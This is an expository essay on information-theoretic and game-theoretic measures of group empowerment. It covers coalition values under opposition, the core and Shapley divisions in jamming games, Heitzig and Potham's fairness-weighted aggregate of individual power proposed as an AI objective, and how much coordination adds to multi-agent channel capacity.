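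Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in two games where agents collect apples but do better as a group if they restrain themselves or help clean a river. Groups with the reward collected more in total than groups without it. In one case, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its movements revealed apples that a neighbour couldn't see. Unlike empowerment, the reward counts only the influence an agent has under its current policy. It also doesn't distinguish helping from hindering, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways.

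## What a coalition can secure when outsiders oppose it

Agents with separate channels interfere with each other only because each is pursuing its own influence. On a fourth view, group empowerment is the influence that a group keeps even when everyone outside it deliberately obstructs it. Influence that the group has only because a neighbour refrains from ruining its plans does not count.

### The value of a coalition

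A coalition S is any set of agents who act together. Its members choose a policy for their actions, and the outsiders, who know the policy but not the actions drawn from it, choose whatever behaviour hides those actions best. The coalition's value is

v(S) = max min I(A_S; R),

where A_S stands for the members' actions, the maximum is over the coalition's policies and the minimum is over the outsiders'. This is a noise baseline with the most damaging noise available.

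At the two-key door, each person alone has a value of zero, because the other can refuse to turn their key. Each person at the staircase light also has a value of zero, because the other can flip the second switch at random. Each pair together has a value of 1 bit. In Cohen's locked room, the other nine reduce a prisoner's value most by always trying to leave. The prisoner's own attempt then succeeds one time in ten, which gives a value of 0.055 bits. This value fits the republican view of freedom better than the earlier noise baseline did, because it depends on what the other nine could do rather than how often they do it.

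*The Gaussian Multiple Access Wiretap Channel with Selfish Transmitters* (Chou and Yener, 2024) distinguishes the amount a coalition can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do from the amount the outsiders cannot prevent it from getting. For the second amount, the outsiders commit first and the coalition responds. In the paper's setting, the two amounts are equal if the members of each side may coordinate with one another.

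A characteristic function assigns a value to every possible coalition. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced it as the starting point of cooperative game theory. Saad, Han and colleagues (2009) explain in *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* that a coalition normally has no single value, because what it can achieve depends on how everyone else is organized. Assuming that all the outsiders unite against the coalition gives it a single value.

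### Why merging never lowers the total

Let S and T be coalitions with no members in common. Suppose each adopts the policy that guarantees its own value, and the two act independently of each other. Whatever the remaining outsiders do, the chain rule gives

I(A_S, A_T; R) = I(A_S; R) + I(A_T; R | A_S) ≥ I(A_S; R) + I(A_T; R).

The inequality holds because S and T act independently, as in the proof of the ceiling on independent action. The first term on the right is at least v(S), since S's policy guarantees that much against any behaviour by non-members, including what T is now doing. For the same reason the second term is at least v(T). The merged coalition can therefore guarantee v(S) + v(T), and its best policy may do better, so

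v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

The values are superadditive in every channel, but only because T counts as an opponent when S is valued alone and stops opposing S when the two merge. Suppose a light is on whenever either of two switches is up. Each person has 1 bit of empowerment if the other's switch stays down. The pair also has 1 bit, which is less than the sum of 2, so empowerment is subadditive when the partner is idle. If the partner is hostile and keeps the light on, each person alone has zero, but the pair still has 1 bit, so empowerment is superadditive. Superadditivity under opposition therefore doesn't show that the members' actions complement each other.

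The proof allows members to coordinate inside their own coalition, so it covers the radio transmitters in Mathur, Sankar and Mandayam (2008), *Coalitions in Cooperative Wireless Networks*, which coordinate perfectly within a coalition and are assumed to face jamming from everyone outside it. Mathur and colleagues prove that the coalition of all transmitters is worth at least as much as any set of smaller coalitions it could be split into, and the argument above extends this to the merger of any two coalitions. Saad and colleagues therefore appear to be mistaken in describing the game as not superadditive.

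### Divisions that no coalition would reject

Even if everyone joins, the members may disagree about how to share the total. The core is the set of divisions that give every coalition at least its own value, so no coalition could do better by leaving. Superadditivity does not guarantee that such a division exists. Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* gives an example with three players, where each player alone is worth nothing, any pair is worth *a*, and all three together are worth *b*. A core division exists only if *b* is at least 1.5 times *a*.

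A committee of three that decides by majority vote can have an empty or non-empty core, depending on whether its members can coordinate. One member alone has no guaranteed influence, and all three together have 1 bit. If two members can coordinate, they outvote the third and also have 1 bit. Every pair would then demand the whole total, so the core is empty. If members must vote independently, the third can vote at random, which leaves the other two with 0.5 bits, like the canoeists. Equal shares of a third of a bit then give each pair 0.67 bits, more than it could secure by leaving. Mathur and colleagues likewise report that the core can be empty when transmitters coordinate perfectly.

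### Three people who can jam each other

*A Game-theoretic Look at the Gaussian Multiaccess Channel* (La and Anantharam, 2003) applies these ideas to radio users who share one receiver. Every user wants a higher data rate, and a group can argue for a larger share by threatening to jam the others. The same mathematics describes people pushing one cart. Coalition members push independently, but jammers have nothing to convey, so they can all push the same way at once.

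In La and Anantharam's game, a sender can communicate nothing if the jammers' combined power exceeds its own, because they can imitate its signal and the receiver cannot tell the false message from the true one. A secret shared by the sender and receiver would let the receiver tell them apart, and measuring influence by mutual information amounts to assuming that they share one.

Suppose A, B and C can push with powers of 5, 4 and 0.1, against noise of power 1. If B and C combine against A, their coordinated power is (√4 + √0.1)², or 5.36. A's value measured by mutual information is then ½ log₂(1 + 5/6.36), or 0.418 bits. In the jamming game, A's value is zero because B and C's combined power exceeds A's. The last column of the table below gives the limits that define the capacity region, which assume that the receiver knows what the outsiders did. All values in the table are in bits.

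| Coalition | Outsiders oppose (mutual information) | Outsiders oppose (La and Anantharam's game) | Outsiders' signals known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.418 | 0 | 1.292 |
| B | 0.308 | 0 | 1.161 |
| C | 0.004 | 0 | 0.069 |
| A and B | 1.599 | 1.599 | 1.661 |
| A and C | 0.507 | 0.500 | 1.304 |
| B and C | 0.376 | 0 | 1.175 |
| All three | 1.668 | 1.668 | 1.668 |

With known signals, C adds less as the coalition it joins grows. It adds 0.069 bits on its own, 0.012 when it joins A, and 0.007 when it joins A and B. In the jamming game, C adds nothing on its own, 0.5 bits when it joins A, and 0.069 when it joins A and B. The 0.5 bits come almost entirely from C changing sides, because B's power of 4 is too little to silence A without C's help.

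The Shapley value, which averages what each member adds over all the orders of joining, divides the 1.668 bits as follows, apart from rounding:

| Member | Outsiders oppose (mutual information) | Outsiders oppose (La and Anantharam's game) | Outsiders' signals known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.869 | 0.906 | 0.884 |
| B | 0.748 | 0.656 | 0.754 |
| C | 0.050 | 0.106 | 0.030 |

In the jamming game, the Shapley value gives A and B a total of 1.562 bits. They could secure 1.599 bits without C, even with C jamming them, so the Shapley value lies outside the core. Most of C's share comes from the one order in six in which A joins first and C second, where C is credited with keeping A from being silenced. Once A and B are allies, A no longer needs C for this, so they have no reason to give C bits for it.

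The core of this game is never empty, though. If a division uses the whole total and gives no coalition more than its known-signals value, each coalition gets at least the total minus the outsiders' known-signals value. By the chain rule, that difference is the information the coalition conveys while the outsiders push independently at full power. Jamming can only reduce this information, so each coalition gets at least its value in this game, and the division is in the core. For A and B, the difference is 1.668 − 0.069 = 1.599 bits, which equals their value. The known-signals Shapley value in the last column is one such division.

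Madiman reports that the jamming game has a non-empty core and that its Shapley value may lie outside the core, but discusses these results alongside games in which a coalition's value is a cap on its share. If the values were caps in this example, the core would be empty because A, B and C would each be limited to zero. The results hold when the values are minimum demands, as Saad and colleagues present them. Caps do suit the known-signals game, where, as Madiman notes, diminishing returns ensure that the Shapley value respects all of them.

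La and Anantharam replace the Shapley value with an "envy-free" rule, under which a stronger member who used only as much power as a weaker one should get the weaker one's share. Together with efficiency and equal treatment, this requirement determines a single division, which always lies in the core. C gets a third of what three people as weak as C could convey, or 0.063 bits. B gets 0.765 bits, which is half of what C and two people as strong as B could convey together, after subtracting C's share. A gets the remaining 0.840 bits. According to Chou and Yener, the shares are nearly equal when the noise is weak and nearly proportional to power when it is strong.

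Core membership is a weak test by itself. Giving A all 1.668 bits would also satisfy every coalition's minimum demand in the jamming game, even though A can never convey more than 1.292 bits.

### Power when the total reward is fixed

Opposition is built into constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner study power in such games in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (posted on LessWrong as midco and TurnTrout, 2021). They measure power in expected reward, not in bits. A player's power is the highest expected reward the player can get by choosing their own action while everyone else's strategy stays fixed, averaged over a range of goals the player might have.

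The players' powers always add up to at least c, the sum of the rewards from their actual strategies, because each player's best action for a given goal earns at least as much as their actual strategy. The two totals are equal only if every player is already responding as well as possible for every goal that could arise, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in these games.

Suppose A and B each show one side of a coin. A wins 1 if the sides match, B wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing, so the payoffs always total c = 1. If both always show heads, A already wins and has a power of 1. B could win by switching to tails, so B also has a power of 1. The powers sum to 2 because they include a win for each player, although only one can win. If both choose at random, neither can win more than half the time, so each has a power of 1/2 and the sum is 1.

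Stavrianos and Turner conclude that power becomes scarcer as players improve, because better players leave fewer mistakes to exploit. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo objects that the measure is misleading because it assigns people more collective power the worse they all play, and he suggests using each player's share of the total instead. Turner replies that a fixed total would hide a real change in how exploitable the players are. His reply is sound if the sum is meant to measure opportunities, but such a sum doesn't reliably show what the group could obtain, since nobody can take all the opportunities at once.

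Turner first considered defining power as the ability to get one's way even when everyone else does their best to prevent it, but dropped the idea. That definition has the opposite bias. If the goals are known, the amounts that players can guarantee never add up to more than c, because they could all play their guaranteeing strategies at once. In the coin game, each player can guarantee ½ by choosing at random, whatever the other does.

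The theorem doesn't carry over to empowerment. Two people who each control a separate lamp have 1 bit of empowerment each, and neither person's control reduces the other's. Stavrianos and Turner conjecture that some scarcity of power also exists in games without a fixed total, but they have proved it only for constant-sum games.

### Neighbours who are merely indifferent

Few outsiders set out to do a coalition as much harm as they can. Ray calls the assumption that they do "bloodthirsty" and gives the example of two firms that sell the same product. Either could flood the market and wipe out the other's profit, so the characteristic function gives each firm alone a value of zero. But flooding the market would also hurt the firm that did it, so a firm that walks away from negotiations can expect the ordinary profits of competition and would reject any agreement that paid less. Similarly,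 someone whose neighbour never touches the second staircase switch has full control of the light every night, yet has a value of zero under this assumption.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, as Ray quotes them, granted that outsiders would naturally rather help themselves than harm the coalition. They replied that the ability to inflict losses puts pressure on an opponent, who may pay to avoid them, but admitted that the real justification would have to be success in examples. In *The Power of a Coalition* (1963), Maschler proposed a measure that also accounts for the players' bargaining abilities, moral codes and expectations. This measure needs far more information than the channel provides.

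A better defence is that the worst case measures how secure someone's control is. A tenant whose landlord could evict them at will has an insecure home even if the landlord is kind, and a figure based on the landlord's usual behaviour would miss this. This does not make the worst case a good estimate of the control people usually have.

How much the worst case understates an agent's empowerment depends on what its neighbours would otherwise be doing. On the cart, A has 1.29 bits if B and C stand still, 0.49 if they push independently at full power for their own purposes, and 0.42 if they combine to jam A. Most of A's loss therefore comes from B and C being active at all, and their combining against A removes only another 0.07 bits. The worst-case figure is therefore nearly accurate for an agent with busy neighbours, but far too low for one whose neighbours will reliably do nothing.

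## Individual power combined by a fairness rule

A coalition's guaranteed influence belongs to the whole group, and its members then have to divide it. A fifth view holds that only individual people have power that matters, so an analyst should measure each person's power first and build the population's figure from the results. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, turn this view into a formula and propose it as an objective for AI systems. The formula rates how well a person could attain each of many possible goals, combines those ratings into one figure for the person, and then combines these figures across people.

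### From goals to individual power

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states of the world that someone might want, such as all the states in which a door is open. They do not try to find out which goal a person has. Instead, they take a list of possible goals and consider, for each one, how likely the person would be to attain it if they pursued it. This attainment probability, C, is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise

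C(s) = γ × the average of C(s′) over the possible next states s′,

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so that goals count for less the longer they take. The average depends on how the person would act, which comes from a model of human behaviour. The model can include mistakes and habits, whereas empowerment assumes the best possible use of the channel.

Individual power combines these probabilities:

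I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, over all possible goals.

Someone who can reliably attain any one of eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives reliability more weight. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes of its own. The second person can then attain any one of four outcomes with probability ½. With ζ = 1, both people would have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the first still has 1 bit, but the second has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

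Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of axioms. Relabelling the goals or adding one that the person cannot reach must not change the person's power. Shifting probability from a harder goal to an easier one must increase it. Multiplying every C by the same factor must not change which of two situations gives more power, so the exponent must be fixed. A person's power in two unconnected situations must add up, so the formula needs a logarithm. The axioms leave the value of ζ open. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. Full control over k outcomes then gives log₂ k bits, and having no influence over a fair lottery among them gives −log₂ k.

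Individual power can be negative only if the list of goals leaves out those that already hold, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' list does. Heitzig and Potham normally include the present state as an attained goal, which keeps individual power at zero or above. The examples below leave out the present state, ignore discounting, and set ζ to 2 unless they give another value.

### Why goals and not capacity

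Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the relationship precise through a quantity they call goal revelation, which is the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events. They prove that

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information conveyed by the person's actual behaviour ≤ empowerment.

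The floor comes from a guessing argument. Suppose no course of events can satisfy two goals, and an observer guesses which goal the person had by looking at which one came about. If people usually attain what they pursue, the guess is usually right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this success rate into a minimum number of bits. For N equally likely goals and individual power between 0 and log₂ N, the floor is

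c × I + (1 − c) × log₂[(N − 2^I)/(N − 1)], where c = 2^I/N.

The floor rises with individual power and reaches log₂ N when the person can attain every goal with certainty. The other two inequalities hold because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, and because no behaviour can convey more information than the channel's capacity.

Individual power can be larger than empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that it is never smaller for a single choice by a fully rational person with ζ = 1 and one goal per outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore place a function of individual power, rather than individual power itself, at the bottom of the chain. In their simulation of 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, individual power averaged 1.23 bits, empowerment 0.59, goal revelation 0.50, and that function 0.27.

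The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of these environments. The same state was best by both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Chance would produce a match in only 2%, so the measures are clearly related, but the best state by one measure was often not the best by another. The simulation also made agreement more likely by counting every outcome as a possible goal.

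The measures disagree completely in two constructed cases. The first extends the example of the seven switches. A robot can either leave the switches working and keep four rooms locked, or unlock the rooms and disable the switches. The switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. The rooms give log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits, because the person can enter any of the four at any of the three steps, or stay out. If the person's only possible goals are to enter one of the rooms, the switches are useless, but a robot that maximized empowerment would still keep the rooms locked.

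In the second case, a person has two possible goals and a panel with a button for each. A button works nine times out of ten and otherwise achieves neither goal. Someone then swaps the wires. If the person keeps pressing the original button for their goal, they never attain it, so C falls from 0.9 to 0 for both goals. Goal revelation remains 0.9 bits because an observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal from the outcome. The capacity also stays at 0.9 bits because the swap only relabels the actions.

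The swapped panel shows how much individual power depends on the model of the person. The person still has the same influence but no longer knows which button does what, and would regain everything by noticing the swap and pressing the other button. Their individual power falls only because the model predicts that they will keep pressing the wrong button.

The result for the rooms depends on the list of goals. If every state of the world counts as a goal, the switches offer 64 attainable goals (the patterns with at most three switches changed), or 6 bits. The rooms offer only five, including staying out, or 2.32 bits. Individual power would then also be higher with the switches. Heitzig and Potham suggest counting every state as a goal as one way to avoid a hand-picked list, which someone could get wrong or manipulate. But this would bring back the fault they find in capacity, so a goal-based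 measure has an advantage only if the goals are chosen sensibly.

### The rule for a population

The population's aggregate power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), over all people,

where ξ (xi) sets how strongly the rule favours people with little power. Take ξ = 1 and two people with powers of 3 and 1 bits. The sum is ⅛ + ½ = 0.625, so P is 0.68. If both have 2 bits, the sum is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5 and P is 1. The individual powers add up to 4 in both cases, but the rule prefers the equal division.

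With ξ = 1, the rule in effect takes the reciprocal of the number of goals each person can attain and adds these up, so the person with the fewest attainable goals contributes most to the sum. P can never exceed the power of the weakest person, whereas a group's joint capacity is at least as large as any member's empowerment over the same outcome. Each additional person also adds a term to the sum, which lowers P. Two people with 2 bits each have a P of 1, and four such people have a P of 0. P is therefore suitable only for comparing situations with the same people. Heitzig and Potham keep the set of people fixed and expect problems of population ethics in very large settings.

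They derive this rule from axioms too. Individualism requires P to depend on nothing except people's individual powers. P must also treat everyone alike and rise when anyone's power rises, and people whose power stays the same must not affect a comparison. Together, these requirements mean that P depends on a sum with one term per person. Three further axioms determine the terms:

- Disempowerment focus: adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged.
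- Delay invariance: discounting everyone's attainment probabilities by the same factor does not change which of two situations ranks higher.
- Inequality aversion: moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, as long as the weaker person does not overtake the stronger.

Delay invariance leaves only three kinds of term: one proportional to I, one that grows exponentially with I, and −2^(−ξI), which rises towards zero. Disempowerment focus excludes the first two because unlimited power would make them infinite. Inequality aversion therefore follows from the other axioms, although Heitzig and Potham list it separately. Someone who finds the rule too egalitarian also has to reject one of those other axioms.

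### Why the aggregate does not add up

One person's power adds up across unconnected situations, but Heitzig and Potham say they cannot demand the same of P for several people. Suppose A and B take part in two unconnected situations. In each situation, one person has 3 bits of power and the other has 1, which gives a P of 0.68. If A is the stronger person both times, A has 6 bits in total and B has 2, so the overall P is 1.91. If each is the stronger person once, both have 4 bits and the overall P is 3. The overall P therefore cannot be calculated from the two separate values of P, which are 0.68 in both cases.

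The concern for weaker people makes additivity across situations impossible. Heitzig and Potham attribute the impossibility to delay invariance, but a plain sum of everyone's power satisfies delay invariance and is additive. The plain sum fails on disempowerment focus and inequality aversion, the two requirements that express concern for weaker people. An aggregate that protects them has to depend on whether the same people are weak in every situation.

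### How much protection the rule gives

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier form of the proposal, sets ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. If two people have 1 bit each and one loses it, no gain for the other can make up for that. Smaller losses for people with many options are easier to offset. If someone with 20 options loses one, two more options for another person with 20, or five more for a person with 40, would compensate.

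The protection of the last bit weakens as the population grows. With ξ = 1 and three people who have 1 bit each, P rises if one person loses everything and the other two end up with more than 2 bits each. The 2026 paper proves that if everyone starts with 1 bit, gains for k other people cannot make up for one person's loss of that bit as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This limit is one other person for ξ = 1, three for ξ = 2 and seven for ξ = 3. To guarantee the same protection with eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33.

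### Other people's goals as a baseline

Measuring one person's power still requires a baseline for how everyone else behaves. Heitzig and Potham average the other people's behaviour over all the goals those people might have. This is a noise baseline in which the noise comes from people pursuing their own goals.

It handles some of the earlier examples well. In the canoe, each person can reach either branch three times out of four, so each has 0.17 bits and P is −0.83. In the boat where only A can steer, A has 1 bit and B has −1, so P is −1.32. Joint capacity was 1 bit in both cases. In Cohen's locked room, if each prisoner is equally likely to want to leave or stay, each has about 0.06 bits, compared with 1 bit in the room that everyone can leave. The individual figures therefore reflect the prisoners' predicament, as empowerment did under a noise baseline.

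The baseline handles cooperation less well. At the two-key door, suppose the possible goals are to have the door open and to have it shut. B turns the key only when B wants the door open, which is half the time on average. A can always keep the door shut but can get it open only half the time, so A has log₂(1 + ¼), or 0.32 bits. B has the same, and P is −0.68. The door opens whenever both people want it open, but the calculation gives that case no more weight than the case in which B wants the opposite.

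The shortfall grows with the number of people whose help is needed. With the ten-key vault, a person who wants it open succeeds one time in 512, which gives about 0.000006 bits. If all ten shared that aim, they would open it every time.

Now suppose A and B each have their own door with a faulty lock, so that turning the key opens the door only half the time. Each person again has 0.32 bits, as at the two-key door, so by Individualism P is again −0.68. But A and B could reliably open the two-key door by agreeing to, whereas no agreement would help with the faulty locks. Any aggregate that depends only on the individual figures has the same value in both cases, despite this difference.

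### Whose power counts, and how it arises

Development economists and philosophers have had a similar dispute about the capability approach, which judges how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and be. *Collectivity in the Capability Approach*, a 2013 issue of the research bulletin *Maitreyee*, presents both sides. In it, Solava Ibrahim argues for "collective capabilities", which people gain by acting together and could not achieve alone. Ibrahim also cites Frances Stewart's view that a group's capabilities are not simply the sum or average of its members'. The chapter *Individualism and the Capability Approach* also argues that an account of capabilities should include those that no individual can achieve alone.

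Amartya Sen, who founded the approach, prefers to call most of these "socially dependent individual capabilities". Ibrahim reports Sen's point that people belong to many groups, some of which restrict their members' freedom. Sabina Alkire adds that attributing a capability to a group can hide members who do not value it or who lose by it, much as joint capacity hid the passenger in the boat.

In LibreTexts' *Collective capabilities*, Ingrid Robeyns takes a middle position, treating collective capabilities as personal capabilities that people can secure only through group action. Learning a language requires help from others but not group action. Winning the vote for people who lack it does require group action, although each person then has the vote individually.

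Heitzig and Potham's proposal combines the claim that only individuals' power counts with a method of averaging over everyone else's goals. The averaging is why the figures at the two-key door are so low. An analyst could keep the claim and change the method, for example by assuming that B helps A with whatever A wants. A would then have 1 bit. Assuming that A helps B in the same way would give B 1 bit too, but the two assumptions conflict whenever A and B want different things. Averaging avoids this double counting, but it treats having a willing partner as good luck.

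### Collective power for every subgroup

Heitzig and Potham mention another solution in a footnote, which is to define the collective power of every group of people by its ability to attain collective goals, and to base P on the powers of all groups. At the two-key door, A and B together could attain either "open" or "shut", so the pair would have 1 bit, which would distinguish this case from the faulty locks.

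The footnote doesn't develop the idea, which would need several things that the individual version does not, including a list of possible goals for every group, even groups whose members have never met, and a definition of what a group can attain. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) says that a group can achieve a goal if each member has a strategy such that the strategies together achieve it. In its example, two friends, Joan and Fred, arrange to meet at a chess tournament at noon. Each can get there alone, and if both do, they achieve the goal of meeting.

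Under this definition, as with joint capacity, any two strangers at the two-key door can open it, whether or not they would think of trying. Collective power in Heitzig and Potham's sense would require a probability of success, and therefore a model of how each group would behave if it pursued a shared goal.

The groups would also need weights. Ten people form 1,013 groups of two or more, so if each group added a term to the sum as each person does, almost all the terms would be for groups. Because the rule gives most weight to whoever has least power, groups that can do very little together would dominate the result. Giving groups less weight would avoid this, but the existing axioms don't determine how much less.

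### Norms and expectations

Measures of individual power can also reflect some cooperation without measuring the power of groups, because the attainment probabilities depend on how people are likely to behave. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham model each person as acting partly from habit and partly on expectations about what others will do. Social norms shape both. For instance, people passing each other in the street usually avoid collisions without arranging it, so a model that includes this norm assigns each of them a higher probability of getting where they want to go.

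The same can happen at the two-key door. Suppose people by custom turn their keys when asked, and B does so nine times out of ten, regardless of what B wants. The model can treat A's request as an earlier action that B responds to. A's chance of getting the door open rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and A's power rises from 0.32 to 0.86 bits. If A responds to B's requests in the same way, P rises from −0.68 to −0.14.

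This reply answers much of the objection where customs are settled. Unlike joint capacity, the measure counts only the cooperation that people are likely to provide, so its results are only as good as the behavioural model. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" if the model is convenient but inaccurate. If it overestimates how readily people help one another, everyone's power will look greater than it is.

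The reply is weakest for cooperation that has not yet begun. In Robeyns's example, one person campaigning alone for the vote has almost no chance, but a mass movement may succeed. Before the movement exists, a model based on people's usual behaviour would predict little joint action and so assign each person almost no power to win the vote.

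## How much coordination adds and what communication it needs

Views of group empowerment differ on whether to count the power people would gain from a mass movement they could form but have not. Joint capacity includes any coordination that would help, without accounting for the communication it would need, while independent-action capacity includes no coordination. The choice between them matters most when coordination adds a lot and requires a lot of communication.

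### A search of 1.5 million channels

In *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, Capdepuy and colleagues measured how much coordination adds by enumerating channels with two agents, two actions each and four possible outcomes, where every probability is 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. Each of the four joint actions can have any of 35 outcome distributions, which gives 35⁴, or 1,500,625, channels. For each channel they computed the two capacities and the coordination in the best joint plan, meaning the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

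Coordination at most doubled the capacity, including in searches with other numbers of actions. The canoe reaches this limit, with 0.5 bits for independent paddlers and 1 bit for coordinated ones. The searches' algorithm for independent action can underestimate the true capacity, but that error would overstate the benefit of coordination, so it can't have hidden a channel where coordination more than doubles capacity.

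The rule fails when the agents have more actions. Suppose two people, A and B, each turn a dial with n settings. If the dials match, a display shows the setting, and otherwise it stays dark. With a shared plan, they can produce any of the n + 1 outcomes, so their joint capacity is log₂(n + 1) bits. But if B's dial stays on one setting, A can only show that setting or keep the display dark, which is 1 bit. The same holds for B, so by the ceiling on independent action, without a plan they have at most 2 bits together, however many settings the dials have. With 16 settings, the joint capacity is log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits, more than twice that ceiling. The ratio of joint capacity to capacity without a plan grows without limit as n increases.

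The true figure for independent action is lower than 2 bits. If both people use only two of the settings, half the time each, they have 1.5 bits. Using more settings makes matches rarer, and two people who spread their choices evenly over all 16 have only 0.59 bits. To bound every independent policy, let c be the probability that the dials match. The Cauchy–Schwarz and Jensen inequalities then limit the information to

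−2c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂(1 − c),

which peaks at about 1.51 bits. Coordination therefore more than doubles the capacity from eight settings upwards. An exhaustive search like the one in 2012 could not have covered such devices. With eight settings there are 64 joint actions and nine outcomes, and the same grid of probabilities gives about 10¹⁷² channels.

The ratio also has no upper limit for the channels that Seshadri and colleagues constructed. A large gain can require a lot of coordination. On the device with 16 settings, a plan that yields all 4.09 bits and spreads its mismatches evenly contains 3.45 bits of coordination, but the gain over independent action is only about 2.6 bits. An analyst who credits the pair with its joint capacity is therefore assuming more bits of coordination than the pair gains in influence.

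### More gain than coordination

When two people may each put a weight on a scale, coordination raises the capacity from 1.5 bits to 1.585 bits. In the best joint plan, both add their weights a third of the time, neither does a third of the time, and each person adds a weight alone a sixth of the time. This plan contains 0.082 bits of coordination, slightly less than the 0.085 bits of capacity it adds.

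Capdepuy and colleagues had expected the gain never to exceed the coordination. This held for most channels in their search, but not all. They could not explain the exceptions, but suggested that the shared information might count twice, once as information sent and again as an aid to sending the rest. They also noticed that the effect was stronger when the agents operated below capacity.

A short calculation accounts for both observations. Let each person still add the weight half the time, and let t be the probability that both do the same thing. Write h(t) for the entropy of an event with probability t. Then

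information = h(t) + t

coordination = 1 − h(t).

| Probability that both do the same | Coordination (bits) | Gain over 1.5 bits | Gain per bit of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 0.000003 | 0.0010 | 346 |
| 0.51 | 0.0003 | 0.0097 | 34 |
| 0.55 | 0.0072 | 0.0428 | 5.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.0290 | 0.0710 | 2.4 |
| 2/3 | 0.0817 | 0.0850 | 1.04 |

The bottom row, the case from 2012, is the least favourable in the table because the first small amount of coordination has by far the highest return.

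When the two agents act independently, t is ½. In the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, matching actions then score 2 bits, while differing actions score only 1 bit because they share a reading of 1. Moving 1% of the probability from differing to matching actions therefore adds nearly 0.01 bits. This shift requires much less than 0.01 bits of coordination, because the mutual information between the actions is at its minimum of zero when they are independent, and any smooth curve is flat at its minimum. Doubling a small departure from independence roughly doubles the gain and quadruples the coordination required.

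Kosut, Effros and Langberg (2021), in *Every Bit Counts*, give the general formula. For a small amount of coordination a, the gain is approximately

√(2 ln 2 × V × a),

where V is the variance of the scores under the best independent policies. On the scale V is ¼, so the gain is about 0.59√a. The staircase light has the same score for every joint action, so V is zero, and coordination adds nothing there.

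### A facilitator who hears both sides

Coordination is a statistical property of the members' actions, and the members need some way to produce it. Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2016), in *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC*, study a go-between called a cooperation facilitator. Before acting, each member tells the facilitator something about the message they want to convey. The facilitator then sends a few bits back to each member.

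Each member prepares several alternative action sequences for every message. The facilitator looks for a pair of sequences, one from each member, that fits the coordinated plan, and tells the members which ones to use. To find a pair with *a* bits of coordination per step over *n* steps, the facilitator needs to choose among roughly 2ⁿᵃ pairs. Announcing the choice takes about *na* bits, so the facilitator must send about as many bits per step as the actions have coordination. In the scale example, a facilitator who knows both messages can raise the total from 1.5 to 1.585 bits per weighing by sending about 0.082 bits per weighing.

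Noorzad and colleagues prove that for a class of channels, including the scale and the cart that several people push, the gain per bit sent by the facilitator grows without limit as the number of bits shrinks towards zero. As in the table, this is because the gain starts out proportional to the departure from independence, while the number of bits needed starts out proportional to its square. An earlier version, *On the Cost and Benefit of Cooperation* (Noorzad, Effros and Langberg, 2015), states the theorem for every discrete channel on which coordination raises capacity. The 2016 version adds the condition that some better-scoring plan must use only joint actions that the best independent policies already use. If a plan brings in an action that nobody was using, the number of bits needed starts out proportional to how often the members use that action, rather than to the square of how often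 they use it.

For the cart, with pushes as strong as the noise, the papers' formulas imply that the pair can convey almost 80 more bits for every 10,000 pushes if the facilitator knows both messages and sends each person one bit in that time. Kosut and colleagues show that even one bit for a whole series of actions helps. Each member prepares two action sequences per message, and the facilitator announces whether to use the first or the second. Some pairs of sequences happen to get through better than others, and the difference grows with the square root of the series' length, so being able to switch helps more in a longer series. For the weighing scale, their formula implies that a single bit sent before 10,000 weighings adds about 50 bits to the roughly 15,000 that the pair can convey, if the reader is allowed to be wrong 1% of the time.

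The benefit can also be large in absolute terms. *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014) constructs channels in which each of two members has 2ᵐ actions. If a pair of actions is good, the outcome reveals both actions. Every other pair produces only an error mark. In any large block of the table of pairs, almost all pairs are bad, so members who act independently keep producing errors. But every short run along a row or column contains at least one good pair, and a facilitator who knows both messages can tell one member how far to shift along the row to reach it. As m grows, independent members can convey at most about 1.24m bits per step, while members with a facilitator can convey nearly 2m. The facilitator sends only slightly more than log₂ m bits.

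The gain in these results is very large relative to the number of bits the facilitator sends out, but that comparison leaves out the bits the members must report to the facilitator. The gain can never exceed the total number of bits in those reports. The 2015 paper shows this by imagining that each member hears the other's report directly. Each could then work out the facilitator's reply alone, so the facilitator adds nothing that the members couldn't get by sharing their reports with each other. On the scale, the two people must together report at least 0.085 bits per weighing to gain 0.085.

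### Whose information the group sends

Unlike a facilitator's instructions, an outside signal, such as a coin toss that both members see, does not depend on what the members want to convey. Capdepuy and colleagues proved in 2012 that such a signal adds nothing to what the group conveys once the signal itself is subtracted.

Let C be the common signal. Given any particular value of C, the members have nothing else in common, so they act independently. Whatever the outcome then reveals about their actions beyond C is at most the independent-action capacity. This holds for every value of C, so it holds for the average:

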